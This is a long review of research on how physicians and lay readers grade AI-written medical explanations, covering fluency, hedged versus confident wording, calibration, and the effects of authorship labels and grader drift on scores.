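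The overall figures combine answers that failed for a wrong diagnosis, poor reasoning or poor communication. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning. So this judge, much like the human graders, was stricter about the diagnosis, which it could check, than about the reasoning. Not every judge showed this pattern, since Llama-3.1-8B also approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

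Fluency is only one possible explanation. HuatuoGPT-o1 approved everything it scored, which suggests leniency towards any text more than a bias towards good writing. It also favoured its own answers, scoring them 0.096 higher than the other judges did. All four judges were small models, and a stronger one might do much better.

The test also can't show how much better physicians do than automated judges. Answers counted as failures because the human graders scored them low, so those graders' approval rate on the failures had to be zero. A fair comparison would need a second panel of physicians to grade the same 142 answers without seeing the first panel's scores.

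Ajmal M. and colleagues call this an "evaluation illusion", a term from *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Agrawal and colleagues mainly make the broader argument that researchers' choices of data, tasks and metrics can make a model look more useful in practice than it is. Giving weak reasoning high marks because it is fluently written would be one way for a metric to mislead, but an evaluation that involves no prose could have the same fault.

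### Grading the reasons for wrong answers

Two other studies had clinicians grade explanations when the model's answer was often wrong.

In Hou, Zhan and colleagues' *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (2026), four medical experts read short explanations that GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave for questions from nine medical and biomedical benchmarks. The researchers chose questions whose answers had been scored as errors. The experts rated each explanation's logical coherence from 1 to 5. They could see the benchmark's official answer but didn't know which model had written the explanation.

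Experts gave GPT-5's explanations of its wrong answers an average rating of 3.38 and GPT-4o's 2.93, on either side of the middle of the scale. They therefore did not treat a wrong answer as proof of an illogical argument, but they did not give the explanations top marks. There were no explanations of right answers for comparison, so it's unclear how much the errors lowered the ratings.

Hou and colleagues take the difference in coherence as confirmation that GPT-5 reasons better. But coherence is one of the easiest qualities to imitate with good writing, and a perfectly coherent argument can start from a false reading of the case. The experts also classified the errors, and reasoning errors made up a similar share for both models (62.4% for GPT-5 and 59.9% for GPT-4o), even though GPT-5's explanations were more coherent.

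Some of the answers counted as errors were correct. In one case, GPT-5 answered "spindle cell carcinoma of the breast" where the official answer was just "SpindleCellCarcinoma". The experts sometimes preferred GPT-5's answer to the official one. Hou and colleagues don't state how many of the rated explanations this affected, but high marks for those explanations would not show that the prose had misled the graders.

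Graders were much harsher in Lee, Yoo and colleagues' *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025). The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify whether patients were having a heart attack from images of their electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. The models also had to explain each answer by naming the abnormal parts of the trace. An emergency physician and a cardiologist, each with more than ten years' experience of reading electrocardiograms, reviewed a sample of the explanations.

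| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Completely incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 37 | 5 of 37 | 20 of 37 |

The researchers deliberately drew about half of the sample from electrocardiograms that the models had misclassified, so these failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. But some correct answers also had bad explanations. GPT-4o classified 20 of its 40 electrocardiograms correctly. At most two of those 20 could have had an explanation that the two clinicians judged fully correct, and at least three had one they judged completely incorrect.

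They could do so because the explanations made claims that they could check by looking. If a model describes a raised segment in a particular lead, a cardiologist can see whether it is there. The models were also very poor at this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a heart attack in 97% of the patients who were having one and in 94% of those who were not. Catching mistakes that crude says little about subtler ones. (At least one member of the team works for ARPI, which makes the specialised software that beat both models, but this gives no obvious reason to doubt the clinicians' reading of the traces.)

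The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the question graders were asked than from the graders themselves. Hou and colleagues asked whether an argument was coherent, while Lee and colleagues asked whether it accurately described the trace. The polished chest-pain explanation would rate well for coherence but badly for accuracy.

### What physicians weigh in an overall judgement

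Many studies ask for a single overall rating, which leaves each physician to decide how much correctness matters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, measured how physicians make that decision. For each of nine cases, they collected an analysis from each of three physicians and six AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each physician and model had to question a simulated patient, reach a diagnosis and propose treatment. Another 37 physicians then ranked the nine analyses of a case and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

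In earlier interviews with 11 other physicians, several had insisted the diagnosis mattered most. One said that if the diagnosis was wrong, "even the clearest inquiry logic won't help". The rankings supported this less clearly. This table shows how strongly each score predicted a better rank with the other six held constant. The last column assumes the statistical model has the usual logistic form.

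| Quality | Strength of effect | Odds of a better rank, per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 | × 1.8 |
| Logic of the questions to the patient | 0.44 | × 1.6 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 0.36 | × 1.4 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | 0.33 | × 1.4 |
| Coverage of treatment | 0.26 | × 1.3 |
| Coverage of diagnoses | 0.23 | × 1.3 |
| Appropriateness of treatment | 0.18 | × 1.2 |

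"Clinical acceptability" covers coherence, feasibility and awareness of risk, so it is already close to an overall judgement and unsurprisingly predicts another one. It probably also absorbs some of the effect of accuracy, since few physicians would find a dangerous misdiagnosis acceptable. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians care more about a good impression than about the right diagnosis. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the next three qualities could easily change.

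The seven scores also tended to rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.76 between accuracy and soundness of reasoning, and 0.83 between the two treatment scores. As with CLExEval's correlation, this could reflect a halo effect or real differences in ability. A halo effect could also come from the diagnosis itself, because the physicians could see reference answers while scoring and may have rated the reasoning more generously when they knew the diagnosis was correct.

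Xu and colleagues rewrote all the analyses in a uniform style before the ranking, so polish is unlikely to have decided the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 still ranked at the top, roughly level with senior specialists. For those two models at least, a high ranking did not depend on a distinctive prose style. The rewriting would not have removed differences in how much each analysis covered.

The physicians also noticed bad reasoning behind a good answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the few models to identify a rare neurological disease, but graders found its reasoning incoherent and thought it had not supported the diagnosis with evidence. Another physician objected to a model's plan to give large volumes of fluid to a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, because the plan was textbook treatment for kidney injury but did not account for the heart failure.

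Specialists gave slightly lower scores than physicians from other fields on all seven qualities, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### From a high score to a wrong decision

A well-written explanation that led physicians to follow wrong advice about a patient would matter much more than one that earned undeserved marks in a study. High marks are weak evidence that this would happen, partly because graders usually have something to check the explanation against. In the studies by Ajmal M., Hou and Xu and their colleagues, graders had a correct or official answer, and Lee and colleagues' clinicians had the trace itself. A physician who asks a model for advice often has no such answer, although they can examine the patient and order tests.

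Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that written-out reasoning encourages people to defer to AI. In their account, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the text resemble a person thinking, so it seems natural to hand the model a decision that calls for judgement. But people defer, they say, only if they also believe that the model knows more than they do. They want developers to stop giving users a model's reasons for its answers.

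Lack and colleagues present an argument without a new experiment, but they cite earlier work in which adding an explanation increased people's trust even when its content was random and unrelated to the answer. If physicians respond the same way, the quality of the prose might matter less than whether there is an explanation at all.

The management trial is somewhat reassuring because access to GPT-4's fluent advice did not make physicians' decisions noticeably more dangerous. But nobody planted errors in the advice, and GPT-4's suggestions may have been mostly good.

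None of these physician studies changed only an explanation's prose while keeping its findings and inference the same. Ajmal M. and colleagues compared two models that differed in both prose and content, while Xu and colleagues removed the differences in style without measuring their effect. To test directly whether polished prose hides wrong reasoning, researchers would have to give some physicians wrong advice in plain prose and others the same advice in polished prose, then count how many in each group followed it.

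## Does confident or hedged wording change the score?

No published experiment seems to have had physicians grade confident and hedged versions of the same diagnostic explanation. Wording could affect the score if a confident tone keeps a grader from noticing an error or a cautious one makes a sound explanation look weak. Lay readers tend to believe confident text more, but the evidence on physicians is indirect and doesn't show which tone they would score higher.

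### What counts as hedging

Hedging usually means cautious words such as "may" and "cannot exclude". A long differential is also a hedge, because it covers many possibilities even if every sentence sounds certain. Stating a probability is another way to express doubt. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a 20% chance of pneumonia means something very different to a clinician from a 90% chance, and that models often omit the probability.

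A writer is *calibrated* if claims made at 70% prove right about 70% of the time. This can be checked precisely only when the writer states probabilities. "Likely" has no agreed number, so nobody can say whether a writer who was right 60% of the time used the word correctly. A long list of possible diagnoses can't be checked this way either, because it doesn't show how probable each one is.

### Two tones, one wrong diagnosis

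Suppose two writers both misdiagnose the man with the aortic dissection. They think he has acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. One is confident:

> This 61-year-old man with long-standing hypertension has had two hours of acute, severe chest pain. This is acute coronary syndrome. His age and hypertension put him at high risk, and a normal first troponin does not exclude it. Aortic dissection is far less likely because he is not hypotensive and his neurological examination is normal. The probability of acute coronary syndrome is 95%.

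The other hedges:

> This 61-year-old man with long-standing hypertension has had two hours of acute, severe chest pain. This may be acute coronary syndrome. His age and hypertension put him at risk, and a normal first troponin does not exclude it. Aortic dissection seems somewhat less likely because he is not hypotensive and his neurological examination is normal, but these findings do not exclude it. The probability of acute coronary syndrome is 55%.

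Both use the same findings and ignore the difference between the arm pressures. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the diagnosis is right, 0 if it is wrong), so a lower score is better.

| Scale | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA, out of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bond score, out of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brier score | 0.95² = 0.90 | 0.55² = 0.30 |

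The confident and hedged versions both get full marks on R-IDEA because each summarises the case, ranks two diagnoses and cites findings for each diagnosis. The Bond score doesn't depend on tone, and both lists include dissection.

Changing the list of diagnoses would affect the score more than changing the wording. If the confident writer had left out dissection, the text would have lost four R-IDEA points and its score of 5 on the Bond scale. If the hedging writer had not said which diagnosis was more likely, that text would have lost one R-IDEA point. Schaye and colleagues count only specific diagnoses, not labels such as "cardiac".

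### Why the Brier score doesn't always favour caution

The hedged explanation did better on the Brier score only because the diagnosis was wrong. Had the man been having a heart attack, the confident writer would have scored 0.0025 and the hedging writer 0.2025. The score therefore needs many cases. Suppose a writer's leading diagnosis is right for 70 patients out of 100:

| Stated probability | Average Brier score |
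|---|---|
| 95% for every patient | 0.27 |
| 55% for every patient | 0.23 |
| 70% for every patient | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 patients (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0.15 |

Of the writers who give every patient the same number, the one who says 70% scores best, so both overconfidence and excessive caution lower the score. But that number doesn't help decide which patients need a second look. The last writer is calibrated too, but can also tell the safer diagnoses from the doubtful ones, an ability called *discrimination*.

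A grader would learn little from older models' stated confidence, which varied little with the quality of their responses. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), the largest gap between GPT-4o's stated confidence in right and wrong answers was only 5.4%. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

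### Lay readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the wording and length of AI explanations separately. They showed 179 members of the public answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions. Each explanation said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and participants estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates rose with each step up in stated certainty.

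Longer explanations also raised participants' estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the model's confidence. Guessing would give 0.5.

In the experiment, the models wrote a new explanation for each level of certainty, so the content changed as well as the tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The right answer is velocity, but the "not sure" version said the carts might move in different directions, which is false. Readers may have doubted that answer because of this error.

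Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, varied the wording of an AI's answers while keeping the content fixed. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge instead of a plain "Yes" or "No".

| Condition | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
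|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First person ("I'm not sure, but…") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal ("It's not clear, but…") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the answers and improved accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant, although people in that group agreed less often with the hedged answers. The researchers added hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges may have made people more careful with all the answers, which would help a lot when half of them are wrong and much less with a more accurate system.

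These participants were deciding what to believe, not grading. The closest experiment to grading is Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They told several models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either authoritatively or cautiously, then paid online workers to look for errors and rate quality. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found that the workers missed more factual errors in assertive text. The workers also thought the cautious text contained more factual errors than ordinary output, but the researchers found fewer.

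Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' checks is better evidence of bias, although the researchers knew the hypothesis and admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

### Physicians

These results may not carry over to physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker, though still present, among people with clinical training.

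Two experiments showed clinicians an AI's confidence without changing its wording, and their results differ. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased their trust in the AI but also led them to rely on it too much and made their diagnoses less accurate.

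In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians who could see the AI's confidence rated their own confidence at 7.82 when the AI's was high and 7.69 when it was low. Their ratings already differed by 0.07 when they couldn't see the AI's confidence, probably because the same images were hard for both the clinicians and the AI. Showing the AI's confidence therefore added only about 0.06 points to the gap.

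Clinicians' own writing suggests they might prefer hedged text. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of medical notes before and after clinicians edited them. AI software had drafted the notes from conversations with patients. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135.

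But the reworded passages also became longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. By these figures, hedging terms rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words, so most of the increase in their number came from the added length. The list of terms also included ordinary words such as "or" and "if". Direct swaps are more convincing evidence of increased hedging. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, the most common swap, and the reverse was not among the ten most common.

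Clinicians may prefer "possibly" for reasons other than accuracy. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said that phrases such as "low suspicion" can offer legal protection. A physician grading an anonymous explanation doesn't need that protection and might value a firm answer more.

Clinicians hedge more when the evidence is worse. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of clinicians' written reasoning about chest X-rays, they hedged in 84.1% of readings of poor images and 44.2% of readings of good ones. Across all readings, 54.3% were either confident and in agreement with the original report, or hedged and in disagreement with it. This percentage is a poor test of calibration because it counts every hedged reading that agrees with the report as a mismatch, even though a clinician who is 70% sure should hedge and still be right most of the time.

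The CLExEval graders gave fairly high marks to clear explanations of wrong diagnoses, but nobody varied how certain those explanations sounded, so the ratings can't show whether confident or hedged wording changes the score either.

### Do models settle on one answer too early?

A model can also sound too certain by considering too few diagnoses. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reports that this is a general weakness. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved from the differential through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment, and questions could have several right answers. Medical students compared the models' answers with the manual's.

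Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study. Failure rates often exceeded 80% on questions about the differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine their differentials, while models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

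The 80% failure rate depends heavily on the scoring. A response failed unless it included every correct option and excluded every incorrect one. The physician Peter Attia contrasts this with the study's more forgiving accuracy measure, on which the models averaged 81% to 90% overall. In Rao and colleagues' statistical model, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses, which suggests that accuracy on differentials was somewhere above 70%. An AI model that judged each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently, would get all six right only 18% of the time, for a failure rate of 82%.

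The models were worse at differentials, but by much less than the failure rates suggest. The results also don't show whether the models settled too early, because listing one disease too many and stopping at the first idea both counted as failures, and the article doesn't separate them. The study had no physicians for comparison, so it can't show that they would have kept more possibilities open. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held some of the models back.

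The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, does little to answer this question. To calculate it, the study plots a model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and divides the area of the resulting shape by the maximum possible area. This equals the average product of neighbouring accuracies, so a model with 80% in every area gets 0.64. The scores range from 0.64 to 0.78, and Rao and colleagues say they separate models better than accuracy does, but most of the extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90, for example, gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically (correlation 0.98).

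### When hedging deserves credit

All-or-nothing scoring has the advantage that a model can't pass by listing everything. The Bond score doesn't prevent this, and additive rubrics often reward long lists. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020) argues that a useful differential must also exclude diseases of little relevance. *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope* (2025), a study of fainting, gives a point for including the final diagnosis and deducts marks for an overly long list. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), German trainees in general practice worried that the extra possibilities AI raises could lead to "shotgun" testing in practice.

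A penalty based only on length could penalize sound medical judgment, though. A 5% chance of aortic dissection justifies mentioning it, because missing it can kill the patient. Asking writers for probabilities that add up to 100% would be fairer. They could still include a dangerous disease at 5%, but each extra entry would leave less probability for the others.

Cautious wording deserves credit when the case is uncertain. In *The value of doubt*, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) support training models to recognise when the data are too limited for a definite diagnosis, as the developers of the ConfiDx model have done. For the man with chest pain, "a normal troponin at two hours does not exclude a heart attack" is a useful hedge because it identifies a specific gap that a repeat test could fill. "Other causes remain possible" is less useful because it would be true of almost any patient.

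The value of a hedge also depends on the plan that follows it. "Aortic dissection cannot be excluded" is good reasoning if the writer then orders a CT angiogram. If the writer instead orders blood thinners, which are dangerous in a dissection, the same words make the explanation harder to call wrong but don't help the patient. The 19-point rubric covers the plan, but R-IDEA and the Bond score don't, so the two explanations would get the same score on each of those scales.

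## Does it matter who the grader believes wrote the explanation?

Physicians may score the same words differently depending on whether they think a colleague or an AI wrote them. In one study, blinded physicians rated an AI's answers about as accurate as doctors', while physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers clearly lower. Experiments that attributed identical advice to different sources have had mixed results. This matters for o1-preview's R-IDEA scores because its graders saw only the model's answers.

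### Separating the author from the label

A *source effect* is a difference in scores caused by who actually wrote the text, and a *label effect* is one caused by who the grader is told, or believes, wrote it. To separate them, researchers need a two-by-two design that includes explanations by both physicians and AI, and shows each one to half the graders with a physician's name on it and to the other half with an AI's.

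Suppose such a study produced these average scores out of 10:

| True author | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "AI" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| AI | 8.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| **Source effect** | 1.4 | 0.6 | |

The AI's texts score 1.4 points higher than the physicians' when both are labeled as written by a physician, and 0.6 points higher when both are labeled as written by an AI, so the average source effect is 1.0. Compared with the AI label, the physician label raises the score of a physician's text by 0.2 points and an AI's by 1.0, so the average label effect is 0.6. The *interaction* is the difference between the two label effects, 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI label therefore lowers the scores of AI-written texts more than those of physician-written texts, perhaps because it draws attention to habits of style that graders would otherwise overlook.

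A study that simply tells graders the truth produces only two of these four scores, 7.0 for physicians and 7.4 for the AI. The gap of 0.4 follows a general rule:

*gap with honest labels = average source effect − average label effect*

Accurate labels would reduce the AI's measured advantage by more than half in this example, and if the average label effect were above 1.0, the physicians' explanations would score higher than the AI's. A study with no labels, such as Blankson's survey of anonymous answers, avoids this problem as long as graders can't guess the author. Adding an unlabelled group to the two-by-two design would show whether the AI label lowers scores or the physician label raises them.

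### Physicians who knew the author

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied both effects in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. The answers were short advice for patients, not diagnostic explanations.

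Three experiments tested members of the public, with 98, 96 and 100 participants. The participants could not tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. When they had no information about the author, they rated the AI answers that physicians had judged accurate as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers (4.26 against 3.85 out of 5). In the third experiment, each participant saw a randomly chosen label, which gives real numbers for the kind of table above:

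| Answers by | Trust, labelled "Doctor" | Trust, labelled "AI" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4.15 | 3.87 | 0.28 |
| AI, judged accurate | 4.55 | 4.10 | 0.45 |
| AI, judged inaccurate | 4.09 | 3.93 | 0.16 |

Only the effect of 0.45 was statistically significant. Participants trusted answers with a third label, "Doctor assisted by A.I.", no more than those labeled "AI". Shekar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's name helps only when the answer is also good, but they did not test whether 0.45 differs from 0.16. Each average comes from roughly 100 ratings, so that difference could plausibly be chance. They also asked eight questions about each of the three kinds of answer, which makes 24 tests of the labels. Two were significant, both about trust, and chance alone would produce about one.

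The difference was much larger in the physicians' evaluation. Three physicians scored both sets of answers knowing who had written them, and six others from the same institutions scored them blind. Three of the six scored one answer to each question, 75 by doctors and 75 by the AI, and the other three scored the remaining answers. Every answer therefore had three blinded scores and three unblinded ones. For each quality, a physician gave an answer 1 to 3 points, so three physicians' scores total between 3 and 9.

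| Quality | Doctors, blinded | AI, blinded | Doctors, source known | AI, source known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.24 | 8.11 | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Completeness | 7.43 | 7.23 | 7.29 | 6.29 |
| Strength | 7.73 | 7.65 | 7.60 | 7.13 |

The blinded physicians' scores for doctors and the AI did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or strength (how definite a claim the answer makes, whether or not the claim is right). The unblinded physicians scored the AI significantly lower on all three. The doctors' lead in accuracy was 0.13 points among blinded physicians and 1.12 among unblinded ones. The interaction between authorship and blinding was significant for accuracy (p = 0.0000001) and completeness (p = 0.001) but not for strength (p = 0.08).

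Shekar and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but we can calculate them from their means and standard deviations. The AI's scores were lower when physicians knew the source, by about 1.2 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.6 for completeness and 0.4 for strength. The drop in accuracy looks smaller on the scale each physician used, where it is just over a third of a point out of 3. Adding up three physicians' scores evens out some of their individual noise, which makes the standardised effect larger.

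The tiny p-value overstates how much the study shows about physicians in general. It was calculated with the answers as the sample, but the study varied whether graders knew who wrote them, and only three graders knew. If any of those three particularly disliked GPT-3's answers, that would affect the result, although strictness towards everyone would cancel out.

The researchers also did not choose the three graders at random. The graders had already scored the AI's answers in an earlier exercise meant to separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and they scored the doctors' answers afterwards. Physicians looking for an AI's mistakes may find more of them than physicians reading a colleague's advice, whatever they think of AI. Every label was also true, so the study does not show how the graders would have rated a doctor's answer labelled as an AI's.

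The four physicians who classed 44% of the AI's answers as "low accuracy" also knew that an AI had written them. If knowing the source made them harsher, some of the answers that the public "overtrusted" may have been acceptable, which would raise a question about the study's title.

### Identical advice under two names

A cleaner test is to change only the name. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this before large language models were in common use. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history, a set of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, and six of the eight pieces were accurate. Each physician saw the advice credited either to "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, or to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both were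 described as having a record on par with experts in the field.

The physicians rated the advice on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Effect on the rating | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Human label instead of AI label | +0.53 (p = 0.001) | +0.22 (p = 0.165) |
| Inaccurate advice instead of accurate | −1.00 (p < 0.001) | −0.40 (p = 0.002) |
| Change in the label effect when advice was inaccurate | −0.15 (p = 0.368) | −0.12 (p = 0.469) |

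Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the physicians with more expertise in the task marked the AI down. The first row shows a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other, but this doesn't establish a significant difference between the groups. The researchers had planned to analyse the groups separately and did not compare the two label effects. The effects differ by 0.31 points, and a rough comparison using their standard errors (0.15 and 0.16) gives a p-value of about 0.16. The penalty may well grow with expertise, but the data would also fit a penalty of about 0.4 points in both groups.

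There is no good evidence that the penalty depends on the quality of the advice, either. The last row of the table shows only small changes, but the estimates are imprecise because each physician saw just two inaccurate pieces of advice. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.48 to +0.18. At the lower end, a human name would barely raise the rating of inaccurate advice.

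The rating averaged physicians' answers to four questions: how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, whether they trusted the named source, and whether they would consult it again. A radiologist who judged the findings identically under both names could still answer the last two differently. The 0.53 points may therefore partly measure opinions about AI systems rather than a change in how radiologists read the advice. R-IDEA has no questions about trusting the source or consulting it again.

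The label also did not significantly change what the physicians did. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, regardless of its label. Of the radiologists, 28% followed every piece of inaccurate advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. A lower rating for AI advice therefore did not mean that physicians were better at rejecting its mistakes.

A follow-up from 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, had the opposite result. Physicians again received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist, but this time they rated the advice labelled as AI higher. All of the advice was correct, and some came with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. Correctness alone doesn't easily explain the reversal, because radiologists in the 2021 experiment seem to have preferred the human label for accurate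 advice too. The marks may have made the AI seem more capable, or attitudes may have changed between the two experiments. Given these conflicting results, it would be unsafe to assume that an AI label always lowers ratings.

Newer studies of clinicians tend to record who graders think wrote a text rather than assigning it an author label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians guessed at about chance level who had written psychological advice, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. As with the radiation oncologists, though, they may have guessed that an expert wrote the advice because they rated it highly.

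Having several people judge the same text solves part of this problem. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists each read the same 60 abstracts, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and rated its quality. With such data, researchers can compare the ratings of urologists who disagreed about who wrote a particular abstract. Because they all read the same text, its quality can't explain a difference in their ratings. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the guess had influenced the rating or the other way around.

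Label effects among the public are small but fairly consistent. In the first of two studies in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), which collected 1,050 ratings, people found medical advice more reliable and more empathetic when it was labeled as human rather than AI, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. They did not find it easier to understand. Advice credited to a human and an AI together was rated no higher than advice credited to an AI alone. The stigma extends to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 US adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 when an advertisement-style profile didn't mention AI and 3.66 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis. None of these people had the training to check the medicine, so they had more reason than a physician to rely on the label.

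### New scores against old ones

Brodeur and colleagues report no blinding for the R-IDEA grading, and it would have achieved little, because the two graders scored only the model's answers. Since other people had graded the attendings and residents, the reported gap between the model and the physicians has three parts:

*reported gap = source effect + difference in label effects + difference in leniency*

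Here the label effect is the change in an answer's score caused by the grader knowing who wrote it. The difference in label effects is the change for o1-preview's answers minus the change for the physicians' answers. The difference in leniency is how much the new graders differ from the old ones in how leniently they score.

Any penalty the new graders gave o1-preview for being an AI must have been very small, because only two of its answers got less than full marks. If they did mark the model down, as the unblinded physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study may have done, its true lead is larger than the published one.

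Graders' knowledge that the model wrote a note could have raised its scores more than it lowered them. Both graders co-authored a study of what the model could do, and a physician who expects good reasoning may give a vague sentence the benefit of the doubt. R-IDEA's checklist limits this effect, because graders have much less room to interpret whether a note ranks its diagnoses than whether its advice is accurate.

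The physicians' side of the comparison is harder to assess. Mitchell doesn't say whether graders in the earlier study knew which answers came from physicians and which from GPT-4. If they knew and were generous to their colleagues, the physicians' scores are too high and o1-preview's lead is understated, but if they were stricter than the new graders, the lead is overstated. These errors could also cancel out, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain, even though a penalty for the AI label can be almost ruled out.

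GPT-4's scores help show how much of o1-preview's 50-answer lead over the attendings could come from the change of graders. In the earlier study, before the new graders were involved, GPT-4 earned full marks on 47 of 80 answers, 19 more than the attendings. The other 31 answers in the lead are the gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview. That gap could reflect a real improvement or more lenient grading, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

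allenlimd calls such a change in grading standards scorer drift and lists it among the possible distortions in comparisons with earlier results, along with differences between periods and in how the earlier studies selected their physicians. Scorer drift could also have affected the Grey Matters and Landmark results. On the Landmark cases, only the model's scores could contain a label effect, because Goh and colleagues had blinded their graders. The model scored too close to the maximum there for a penalty to have been large.

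Regrading would settle much of this with little work. The new graders could score a few dozen of the old answers from attendings and GPT-4, mixed with some of o1-preview's, with the names removed. If they gave the old answers about the same scores as the original graders did, leniency could not explain the gap.

Researchers can also avoid the problem from the start. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial of ways for clinicians to work with AI, used the same 19-point rubric as the Landmark experiment. Two physicians graded each case without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had answered it. The AI gave 30 answers, five for each of six cases, and the researchers counted only its top three diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the first three next steps it proposed. These answers still contained reasoning for the graders to judge, unlike the bare lists in Brodeur and colleagues'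 emergency experiment.

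## Do high reasoning scores go with sound clinical inference?

Even if the same graders scored everyone's answers with the names removed, an unsound argument could still get a high score. High scores seem to reflect some diagnostic skill, because the models that earn them also do well on tests that involve little prose. But a high score is weak evidence that a particular explanation is sound, and it can't show whether the model reached its diagnosis in the way the explanation describes.

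### High scores for answers with errors

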